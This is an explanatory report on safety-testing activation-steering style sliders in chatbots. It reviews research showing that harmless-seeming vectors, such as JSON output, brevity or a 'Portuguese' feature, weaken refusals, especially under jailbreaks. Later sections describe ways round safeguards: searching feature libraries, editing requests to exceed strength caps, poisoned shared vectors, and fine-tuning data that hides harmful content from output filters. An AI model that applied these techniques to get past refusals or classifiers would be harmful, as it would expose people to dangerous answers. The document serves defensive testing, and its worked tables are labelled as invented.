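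*DIAL* (2026) tests a trained steering method over ten turns and finds that the effect fades. The overall score was 0.75 at the tenth turn, compared with 0.16 for the unsteered model. When the researchers trained the method on longer contexts, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Training a vector only on single answers, as most methods do, may therefore cause some of the fading.

Models also drift without steering. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations in which the model gradually moved away from its usual assistant character, sometimes without the user trying to cause it. A fair test therefore compares the twentieth steered answer with the twentieth unsteered answer, rather than with the first.

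### Tools and written reasoning

Chatbots increasingly act as agents that search, run code and use other software over many steps. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how strong steering had to be to reach half its full effect in a chat and in an agent with simulated tools. The tests covered one behavior in six models with up to 12 billion parameters. Compared with chat, Gemma 3 12B needed 38% less strength in the agent, Llama 3.1 8B needed 21% more, and Qwen 2.5 3B showed no clear difference.

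If a formality slider behaved as Gemma did, its +2 setting, a strength of 9, would have the same effect in an agent as a strength of 14.5 (9 / 0.62) in a chat. In the invented calibration data, a strength of 15 left only 62% of answers unbroken. If the damage shifts along with the effect, the agent would break a similar share of answers. Pinto's comparison doesn't establish that it does, but the possibility is a good reason to calibrate agents separately.

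*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds a direction that influences whether a model uses a tool, and the direction still works on new tasks and interfaces, though in some of these tests the researchers had to readjust the steering strength for the new task. None of this work examines a tone or preference slider in an agent.

The evidence on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, has the same gap. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used vectors to change how often two such models went back over their steps or expressed uncertainty, on 50 tasks not used to make the vectors. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) steered three models toward disclosing when a hint in the question had influenced them. The models used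 hints about as much as before but left this out of their reasoning less often. These studies show that steering can change written reasoning, but not whether a warmth slider would also alter the reasoning behind an answer. Xenos and colleagues switched their model's reasoning off. A provider should test the slider with reasoning switched on, and compare steering both the reasoning and the final answer with steering only the final answer.

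### Larger models

Most of the models in these studies have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and the results conflict on whether steering works better or worse in larger models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering had less effect as the models grew. But *Beyond Multiple Choice* found that, when writing summaries, larger models responded better to steering and degraded less at high strengths. The first study covers one behavior in one model family from 2023, so the second is probably the better guide to style settings. *Beyond Multiple Choice* also found that prompting improved even more with size, so the two methods performed equally well on the larger models.

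*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a significant effect on all five of its large models, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues' warmth vector also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, with real users. Steering therefore still works at that size, but none of these studies measures how often a slider works backwards on the much larger models behind leading chatbots, so a provider has to test that on its own model.

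### A test for one slider

The protocol below tests the formality slider with the five positions calibrated earlier. All the numbers are invented, and another provider might reasonably choose different pass marks.

1. Freeze the model version, vector, layer and strengths. Nobody may adjust them for a particular condition once the test has begun.
2. For each condition, collect 20 requests from each of 300 consenting users. None of these requests may have helped to make or calibrate the vector.
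3. Answer every request once at each of the five positions, and a second time at zero. That makes 36,000 answers per condition. The two answers at zero show how much formality varies by chance.
4. Have a judge model score each answer's formality from 0 to 100 without knowing the slider position. Have people compare a few hundred pairs of answers to check the judge.
5. For long conversations, replay the same 20 user messages at each position and score the last answer.

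The long conversations need two extra checks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) counts sentences and four-word phrases that the model repeats from earlier turns. Both counts rise with length even without steering, so the provider should compare them with the counts from the unsteered conversation. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) switches steering on or off between turns. The provider can likewise return the slider from +2 to zero halfway through and check whether formality returns to normal.

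A request counts as backwards if moving the slider to +2 lowers formality by more than 10 points, a larger drop than chance usually causes between two unsteered answers. A user counts as backwards if the average change across their 20 requests is below zero. The provider needs both figures because, if 5% of requests go backwards, every user might see it happen once in 20 requests, or 5% of users might see it every time. In the second case, the slider is mislabeled for those users. Tan and colleagues found that inputs sometimes fall into two groups that respond in opposite directions, so the second case could happen to users who ask for similar things every day.

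| Measure | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Order | Average formality rises at every step from −2 to +2 |
| Effect | At least half the effect in ordinary English chats |
| Requests that go backwards | At most 10% |
| Users for whom the slider works backwards | Upper end of the 95% interval below 5% |
| Unbroken answers | At least 95% |
| Exam accuracy | Falls by at most 2 points |
| Warmth, length and agreement with false claims | Each changes by at most 5 points out of 100 |

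The provider has to measure a slider's effect on other traits directly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviors on three models, and similarity between the behaviors' vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects. A formality slider may therefore change warmth even if the cosine similarity between the "formal" and "warm" vectors is small.

Here are possible results at +2, with 300 users in each condition:

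| Condition (invented data) | Change in formality | Requests backwards | Users backwards | Upper end of 95% interval | Unbroken answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chats in English | +33 | 5% | 3 | 2.9% | 97% | Pass |
| With developers' system prompts | +27 | 8% | 6 | 4.3% | 97% | Pass |
| Ordinary chats in German | +22 | 12% | 14 | 7.7% | 96% | Fail |
| Turn 20 in English | +19 | 9% | 6 | 4.3% | 88% | Fail |
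| Agent with tools | +41 | 3% | 2 | 2.4% | 91% | Fail |

In German, the slider worked backwards for 14 of the 300 users, or 4.7%. That is below the 5% limit, but the interval runs up to 7.7%, so the true share could well be above the limit. If 100,000 people used the slider in German, it would work backwards for about 4,700 of them at the measured rate. A small test can easily miss such a group. Even if a test of 30 users found no reversals, the true share could still be as high as 12%.

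The other two failures need different remedies. In the agent, the effect is stronger than in a chat and more answers break, so the provider should try a lower strength there. At turn 20, the slider still changes formality but damages the text, so the provider could steer only the start of each answer or reduce the strength as the conversation gets longer. The provider should also check the other slider positions, especially −1, where the intended change is only 12.5 points and random variation can more easily reverse it.

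After any such change, the provider has to repeat the test with new requests, and it should test the graded prompts the same way. If the prompts pass in German and the vector doesn't, the slider can use the prompts for German and the vector for English. Users won't need to know which one it is using.

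## Checking whether harmless settings weaken refusals

The formality test above uses only ordinary requests, so a slider could pass it and still make the model more willing to help with a crime. In several recent studies, settings with no connection to safety had this effect, among them JSON output, shorter answers and a feature labeled "Portuguese". The user in these cases isn't trying to get around anything. (Deliberate removal of safeguards is a separate problem.)

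### How a formatting setting reaches refusals

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three small open-weight models to make them more useful, as a developer might. One vector made the models write valid JSON, a data format, more often. The share of valid outputs from Llama 2 7B rose from 61% to 74%, but the model's attack success rate on 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak also rose, from 0% to 11.5%. A second vector, meant to stop the model refusing harmless requests, raised attack success on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was small because the unsteered model had refused only 2% of harmless requests.

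Harmless settings can weaken refusals partly by changing the first few words of the answer. A model that begins with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket usually goes on to answer, so steering only has to change the opening. Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions token by token and found the biggest differences at the start.

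The other part is geometric. To find a refusal direction, researchers typically take the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. Call this direction *r*, with length 1. A simple model of refusal is that the model refuses when the reading along *r* is high enough. Steering changes that reading:

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha v) = r \cdot h + \alpha\,(r \cdot v)$$

If *r* · *v* is zero, the setting leaves the reading alone. If it's negative, every step up the slider lowers the reading, whatever the slider's label. Take the formality vector (0.6, 0.8) from earlier and suppose that the refusal direction is (−1, 0). Then *r* · *v* = −0.6, and a strength of 5 lowers the reading by 3. Suppose also that the model refuses when the reading is above 2:

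| Request (invented data) | Strength −5 | Strength 0 | Strength +5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly harmful | 9, refuses | 6, refuses | 3, refuses |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 7, refuses | 4, refuses | 1, answers |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 4, refuses | 1, answers | −2, answers |
| Ordinary | 0, answers | −3, answers | −6, answers |

The model still refuses plainly harmful requests at the formal end of the setting, but it complies with the jailbreak. At the casual end, it refuses to tell a user how to kill a process on a computer. A provider that tested only plainly harmful and ordinary requests would miss both changes.

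### Six models and two directions of change

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless settings weaken refusals in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used contrastive activation addition to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them at strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. They gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, both plain and with two simple kinds of jailbreak text. A judge model classified each answer as safe, harmful or incomprehensible.

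Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Most of the large changes needed a jailbreak. Without one, the change was typically under 15 points. One exception was steering Qwen 14B toward self-awareness, which raised attack success from 4% to 42% with no jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

A trait's name didn't reliably predict how its vector would affect refusals. The sycophancy and openness vectors generally weakened refusals, as one might guess, but vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened them. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased false refusals on the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector lowered false refusals but raised attack success. A setting that makes the model refuse more harmful requests therefore isn't automatically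 safe to ship, because it may also make the model refuse harmless ones.

The sycophancy result matters for tone sliders because Kirk and colleagues' warmth vector made their model far more sycophantic. A warmth slider might therefore weaken refusals as well, but none of the studies in this section tested warmth or formality directly.

### Overlap predicts the damage but doesn't fully explain it

Li and colleagues then compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. Vectors pointing away from it tended to raise attack success, and vectors pointing toward it tended to lower it. They also tried removing the overlap before steering:

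$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (r \cdot v)\,r$$

In the example above, this turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which no longer affects the reading along *r*. The table shows how well overlap predicted the effect under the jailbreak with the clearest results. It also shows how much of the average change the removal undid across all three kinds of request.

| Model | Variation explained by overlap | Average change undone by removal |
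| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88% | 19% |

In every model above 3 billion parameters, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors, though the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The relationship was steeper in larger models. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more sensitive, but they didn't scale the vectors to equal length, so longer vectors may account for some of the difference.

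Removing the overlap undid only 15% to 25% of the change in the larger models, far less than expected if overlap were the whole cause. On Qwen 14B, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector that overlaps with one probably overlaps with others that the removal leaves in place. They also suggest that later layers may rebuild the removed part. Measuring overlap is useful for spotting risky vectors early, but removing it is not an adequate repair.

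A vector with no overlap can be risky too. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions, and compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In their main test of Llama 3.1 8B, compliance averaged 4.6% at a steering strength that lowered exam accuracy by less than one point. They also tried 1,000 features from Goodfire's sparse autoencoder, and 817 of them made the model answer at least one of 100 harmful requests. The most effective features had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". The "Portuguese" feature switched the model to Portuguese as intended, but the model also answered a request it had previously refused.

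Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the harmful features and a known refusal direction. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but a difference in steering strength may explain it. Korznikov and colleagues used very large pushes, which in the Llama test were three quarters of the average length of the activations. A push that large, in any direction, may disrupt the computation that produces a refusal. Trait vectors at lower strengths may weaken refusals mainly through overlap with the refusal direction. Nobody has tested this explanation, so a provider shouldn't approve a setting just because its overlap is small.

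### Tests that miss the problem

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, separate three questions about side effects. Does the model keep its general abilities? Does it still refuse plainly harmful requests? And does it still refuse them when someone adds a jailbreak? They steered four small models to reduce false refusals, with training examples that told the model to keep refusing harmful requests. Five steering methods mostly did well on the first two questions and badly on the third. These are the results for difference of means:

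| Model | Safe answers to plain harmful requests, before → after | Safe answers with jailbreaks, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, probably because a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. In Goyal and Daumé's plots, the activations for jailbroken requests lay much closer to those for harmless requests, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to jailbroken ones. Reducing false refusals is unusually risky because it acts on refusals directly, and a tone slider may do less harm. But the results show that testing only requests without jailbreaks can miss most of the damage.

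A fixed list of jailbreaks can also miss some of the weakening in refusals. Xiong and colleagues ran an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. It succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama 2 7B, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with the vector that reduced refusals. The attacker only needs to be able to send text to a model that someone else has steered.

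Exam accuracy, the usual check when setting a slider's range, is almost useless for detecting weakened refusals. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to change refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviors such as sycophancy changed much more, as did moral and political judgments. Steering Llama 3.1 8B to stick to the facts in a supplied text left it partly jailbroken and more likely to agree with toxic statements about social groups. This happened even with conditional steering, which applied the vector only to certain requests and generally reduced side effects.

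Siu and colleagues also describe a way to discard bad settings early that takes little computation. Software compares the steered and unsteered models' predictions at the end of harmless prompts and rejects any combination of layer and strength that changes them too much. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The filter can't replace a test on harmful requests, because a model can behave well on ordinary requests and badly on others, as the steered Llama did.

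### Removing the harmful part of a vector

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, August 2026) describes a better repair, called constrained ablation, from two of the researchers behind the six-model study. It uses the same subtraction as before, but removes a direction chosen through training rather than defaulting to the known refusal direction. The software then scales the vector back to its original length.

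The training has three goals:

1. **Restore refusals.** On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely as the unsteered one to start with words typical of a refusal.
2. **Keep the intended effect.** On requests that bring out the trait, the new vector should lead to nearly the same predictions as the old one.
3. **Avoid new false refusals.** On harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusal words shouldn't become more likely.

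The software optimizes for the refusal goal while treating the other two goals as limits. If the vector exceeds a limit, the software gives that limit more weight in the next training steps, and if the vector is well within it, the software gives it less. The limits are necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one Llama vector, attack success fell below the unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 points and the trait disappeared.

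They tested vectors for three behaviors: self-awareness, accepting correction and seeking power. The table shows mean attack success across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which the training hadn't included.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Constrained ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
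| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On both Qwen models, the corrected vectors made the model safer than it had been without steering. Their intended effect averaged 88% to 113% of its original size, depending on the model, but only about 75% on Qwen 14B at positive strengths. A provider would therefore have to recalibrate the slider after the correction. On borderline requests at strength +1, the corrected Llama vectors raised the false refusal rate by only 3 to 4 points compared with the originals, which brought it roughly back to the unsteered level.

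Li and Kasneci also corrected a vector for conciseness, which is much closer to what a user might want. On Qwen 7B, the original vector raised mean attack success by 8 points. The corrected version lowered it by 12 points relative to the unsteered model and kept answers just as short. This is the best evidence so far that a provider could offer an ordinary style setting without weakening refusals.

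The method has been tested on only three main behaviors and three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. It also fails in some cases that don't show in the averages. Under one jailbreak, with the vector for accepting correction at +1.5, the corrected Llama model's attack success rate was still 12.5 points above its unsteered rate, compared with 47 points above with the original vector. Each vector also needs its own correction. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviors and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the vector still raised attack success by 4.7 points, down from 10.6. A correction trained for that vector lowered attack success by 5.5 points.

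Training one vector takes about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the smaller models. Five sliders with a separate vector for each end would need ten vectors, or about 15 GPU hours per model, which is manageable. The provider would also have to test the corrected vectors together, because Li and Kasneci steered with only one at a time.

### Vectors made from bad examples

The vectors so far came from examples that are not dangerous in themselves. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used insecure code. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write such code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and used the difference to steer the original model.

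On two sets of harmful requests covering 16 categories, the unsteered Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful answers that were coherent enough to count. The steered model gave such answers to 23% and 35% of the requests, compared with 20% and 29% for the fine-tuned model. Steering also did more damage than fine-tuning on the other five models. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had a similar effect on the 27B model. An earlier forum post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, described harmful answers to unrelated questions after steering with a vector optimized on a single example.

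Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause a comparable increase, so the content of the examples evidently matters. Cao and colleagues measured answers to openly harmful requests, which tests refusals more than the broader bad behavior that "misalignment" suggests. Even so, a provider that makes a "confident adviser" vector from a fine-tuned model should check whether the advice in the training data was good.

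The results also show why a provider can't test only the maximum strength. As Cao and colleagues increased the strength, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. By then the model was mostly incoherent rather than safe, with only 4 of its 313 answers coherent enough to count.

### A release check

Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. In a product with sliders, users change the strength each time they move one, so developers would need to test every available setting. The check below is based on the evidence above, but its numbers are invented.

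1. Freeze the settings after any correction, so that the test covers what users will get.
2. Collect 1,000 requests of each of three kinds: plainly harmful, harmful with a range of jailbreaks, and harmless but dangerous-sounding.
3. Answer them all without steering and at every setting in the test.
4. Use the same judge model throughout, count broken answers separately from refusals, and have people check a sample.
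5. Run an automated attack against the settings with the worst results, so that it can adapt to the steered model.

The provider needs to test many harmful requests because a setting can weaken refusals for only some of them. If a setting makes the model answer 4.6% of harmful requests, the average in Korznikov and colleagues' test, a provider that tries ten requests would see none answered about 62% of the time. With 100 requests, the chance of seeing none answered would be under 1%, but the provider needs more to tell a small increase from chance.

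Combinations of slider settings need their own test, because small effects can add up. In the simple model above, two sliders that each lower the refusal reading by 1.5 together lower it by 3, enough for the jailbreak to work. Testing all 3,125 settings of five sliders is impractical, so a provider could start with 93: the unsteered model, the 20 other positions of the individual sliders, the 40 ways to set two sliders to their extremes, and the 32 ways to set all five to their extremes. That takes 279,000 answers and still leaves most combinations untested. If the provider offered eight presets instead of sliders, it could test every preset and the unsteered model with 27,000 answers.

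In this example, a setting passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the change (shown in parentheses) is at most 1 point for plainly harmful requests and at most 3 points for each of the other two measures.

| Setting (invented data) | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | False refusals | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality +2 | +0.1 (0.6) | +0.5 (2.0) | +0.4 (1.3) | Pass |
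| Brevity +2 | +0.2 (0.7) | +1.1 (2.6) | +0.1 (0.9) | Pass |
| Formality +2 and brevity +2 | +0.4 (1.1) | +2.9 (4.6) | −0.2 (0.7) | Fail |
| Formality −2 | −0.1 (0.4) | −1.2 (0.2) | +4.8 (6.4) | Fail |
| Warmth +2 | +0.3 (0.8) | +4.1 (5.9) | −0.9 (0.0) | Fail |

Formality and brevity each pass alone but fail when combined, so the provider could lower both strengths when a user turns up both sliders. Casual writing fails only on false refusals, and it would have looked like the safest setting in the table if the test had measured only attack success. Warmth passes on plain requests but fails with jailbreaks, which is the pattern Goyal and Daumé found.

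If a single vector fails the check, the provider can reduce the range or try constrained ablation, then repeat the check. The provider also needs to run the check on its graded prompts, because an instruction to be warm might weaken refusals too.

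## Keeping users from removing safeguards

Some users will look for the setting that weakens refusals most, however carefully the provider tests its settings. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that someone with access to a model's internals can suppress its refusals, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). A steering control gives users a little of that access, and the provider has to decide how much to give, which depends partly on what misusers can already get elsewhere.

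### People who already have the weights

Owners of open-weight models already have full access to them, and people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has altered. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 24, 2026) reports over 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names advertise that their refusals have been removed. Some have millions of downloads.

Stokel-Walker gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but that count used different labels, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Both counts also rely on labels rather than tests of how the models behave. In one uploader's own tests, an altered model still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the first large study of such models, had examined 8,608 repositories a year earlier and reported that their number was growing.

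Large models need expensive hardware, but that barrier is falling too. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription service that hosts altered open-weight models for people who can't run their own.

### Would a hosted control make things worse?

If anyone can rent a model without refusals for $20 a month, a warmth slider that slightly weakens refusals may not matter much. This argument gets stronger as open-weight models improve. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were almost as good as the leading commercial ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up with American ones. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 exploited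 known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, says that a model without refusals is just an "answering machine" and that most uses of it needn't be malicious.

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and distributing the result to everyone. The same difference applies to steering, since a slider in a popular chatbot would reach people who would never look for an altered model. Downloaded models also come from strangers, and Harabor and colleagues warn that an uploader could have added a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger switches on. Some misusers might therefore prefer a reputable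 company's service. But a company can keep records and close accounts, which should deter people with serious plans.

Which side is right depends on the provider. A company that adds sliders to a widely available open-weight model, as Goodfire did with Llama on Ember, mostly makes misuse more convenient. A company whose model is more capable than anything people can download would be giving misusers something new. Even if downloadable models are almost as good, the gap is largest on the hardest tasks, where help with a serious attack would probably matter most, so that company should accept much less weakening of its safeguards.

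### What each interface gives away

Four interfaces, in order of exposure:

| Interface | What the user chooses | What a misuser gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few tested presets | One of several fixed settings | The weakest preset to aim jailbreaks at |
| Bounded sliders | Strengths within limits | Many combinations, most of them untested |
| Search over a feature library | Directions and strengths | Thousands of directions to try on a refused request |
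| Vectors supplied by the user | Any direction at all | Almost the power of someone who owns the weights |

**Presets** give a misuser little to work with beyond text prompts. Any chatbot user can already write jailbreaks, so a preset adds risk only if it makes them work better. In the worst case that Xiong and colleagues report, automated attacks on a steered model succeeded on nearly 99% of requests, but those tests used small models and uncorrected vectors. A provider with eight presets can test each one thoroughly and remove the part of a vector that weakens refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* finds that this part contributes little to the intended effect.

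**Bounded sliders** still let a misuser search for a harmful combination of settings. The provider can shrink the search by limiting the combined steering strength of all active sliders as well as the range of each. The server has to enforce these limits. If the web page sends a raw strength, a user can edit the request and send 50 instead of 5, so the page should send only a position such as "+2" and let the server look up the strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that a direction that makes a model safer can make it less safe with the opposite sign. A slider for caution should therefore start at the provider's default and move only toward more caution.

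**Feature search** is a much bigger step than presets because the user picks the direction. Suppose each feature has a 5% chance of getting an answer to a given refused request. Korznikov and colleagues measured rates of 1% to 13% for random directions and found harmless features comparably risky. If the chances were independent, at least one of 20 features would work about 64% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight presets that each had a 0.1% chance. The real numbers will differ, since some requests are much harder than others and those tests used very strong steering. A low cap on strength should help a lot, but nobody has measured how much it helps against a user who keeps trying.

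A text box where users describe a trait, like Ember's Auto Steer, carries similar risks. The provider can at least screen the description, and would presumably reject "never refuses". "Confident and direct" would be harder to judge, because it could be an honest request for a writing style.

If users supply their own vectors, the provider has almost no control over what the steering does. A user can label a vector "formal" regardless of its effect. The provider could remove the part of a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction. Li and colleagues found that this consistently reduces the vector's effect on attack success, but vectors with almost no overlap can also weaken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues report that combining several directions can produce an attack that works on new requests, without access to the model's weights.

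Users can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. People share vectors and the examples used to make them, and *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* shows that an attacker can tamper with the examples so that the vector weakens refusals but still works as advertised on ordinary requests. A user who imports a "friendly tutor" vector from a forum could end up with a less safe tutor and have no way of noticing.

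### Goodfire's three measures

Ember offered feature search, so Goodfire had to deal with most of these problems. Before the launch, Goodfire took three measures:

1. It removed features associated with harmful or explicit content and with malicious behavior.
2. It filtered what users sent to the model and what the model wrote.
3. It let safety researchers apply by email for access to the removed features, and assessed each request.

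Removing features was sensible but can't have been enough. It stops a user from turning up a feature for malware, but a moderator reading labels would have no reason to remove "brand identity", one of the Goodfire features that most often bypassed refusals in tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Testing every feature on harmful requests wouldn't produce a short blacklist either, because a feature that breaks refusals on one request often fails on others. Their paper also presents a case in which a harmless-looking feature, applied through a public API, bypassed a production model's refusals.

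Filtering inputs and outputs is the strongest of the three, because it can catch a harmful answer regardless of which feature caused it. Goodfire did not publish how many harmful answers its filters caught or how many harmless ones they blocked.

The third measure let researchers study the dangerous features, but as a safeguard it had the same weakness as the first, because it restricted only the features with alarming labels and left the harmless-looking ones open to every customer. Goodfire could have vetted people for access to the whole feature library, but that would have made Ember a research program rather than a product.

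### How well providers screen fine-tuning

Companies already sell access to prompting and fine-tuning, both of which people can use to get around safeguards. Providers keep selling prompting even though jailbreaks sometimes work. Fine-tuning is closer to steering because the customer changes how the model behaves. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model on them and hosts the result. *Surgery* (2026) points out that this makes the provider fully responsible for the safety of a model that the customer has shaped.

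Before training, providers run classifiers on the examples and reject datasets with too much flagged content, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes. After training, they test the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 safety categories, each with its own pass mark, and says the company blocks a model that fails too many examples in any category. Microsoft also screens the data and then tests the model before the customer can use it.

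According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), layered defenses can detect openly harmful training data. But in one experiment on GPT-4, disguised data got past four layers: data screening, added safety examples, a test after training, and a classifier on the model's output.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested a more thorough method. They gave a Claude model the training data along with the original and fine-tuned models, and asked it to investigate and score the risk from 0 to 10. The agent audited eight malicious fine-tuned models, all of which had passed OpenAI's existing checks, and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that it flagged at different false alarm rates.

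| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Use the full set of tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read data and query models, with a lead auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is a detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false alarms, but it depends on a single audit. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is one false alarm. If none are allowed, detection falls to 6.2%. The version with a lead auditor looks safer, since it caught nearly half of the attacks with no false alarms.

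The first row shows why relying on a fixed list of harmful requests is risky. Several of the malicious models behaved well until a request contained a signal that the attacker had trained them to recognize. A fixed steering vector has no such signal, but a short list can still miss refusals that the vector has weakened.

False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. With a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the auditor would catch about six of them and flag about 100 harmless jobs. Real checks already cause false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed once and then failed with the same settings. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out a fix.

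Some alarms are hard to classify as false, though, because training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues found that one of their harmless models, trained on a less common language, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data still recognize harmful requests but are more likely to comply with requests in general. It proposes measuring how far each training example moves the model toward compliance and removing the examples that move it most before training.

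OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It shut out organizations new to fine-tuning in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027. The email to customers that Tessl quotes attributes the closure to newer models, which follow instructions better and so make prompting cheaper and faster, rather than to the risks of fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (February 2026) still recommended fine-tuning to businesses.

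Providers have tolerated fine-tuning even though they can screen it only partly, so a steering control with similar exposure would have a precedent. The comparison best supports presets, because a preset is fixed, like a fine-tuned model, and the provider can test it before anyone uses it. A user who searches a feature library creates a new version of the model with each feature they select, and the provider has no time to audit each version.

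Output filters may also catch steering more easily. The attack that got past all four layers taught the model to hide harmful content from filters, and a single steering vector probably can't teach a model a new encoding. The advantage is modest because capable models already know many encodings, and a user can ask for one in the prompt.

### Defenses outside the steered model

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* recommends safeguards that act after the model has written its answer. Usually, a separate classifier checks the text and blocks it if it's harmful. The provider must not steer the classifier. If the provider had the steered model judge its own answers, a vector that weakened the model's refusals could also weaken its judgment.

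A classifier that blocks harmful answers reduces the added harm from steering but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a steering setting raises the share of harmful requests the model answers from 2% to 10%, and the classifier blocks 95% of harmful answers in both cases. The share that reaches the user then rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. This is far below 10% but still five times the share without that setting, and someone seeking harmful answers can try again.

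Classifiers have other limits. They can miss encoded text that they would have blocked in plain English. A classifier that checks one answer at a time can miss a harmful project that the user has split into innocent-looking questions. Chatbots usually show text as they write it, so the provider either delays the answer until the check is finished or risks showing the first part of something it later blocks. And a classifier for dangerous content won't detect that a warmth setting has made the model more sycophantic.

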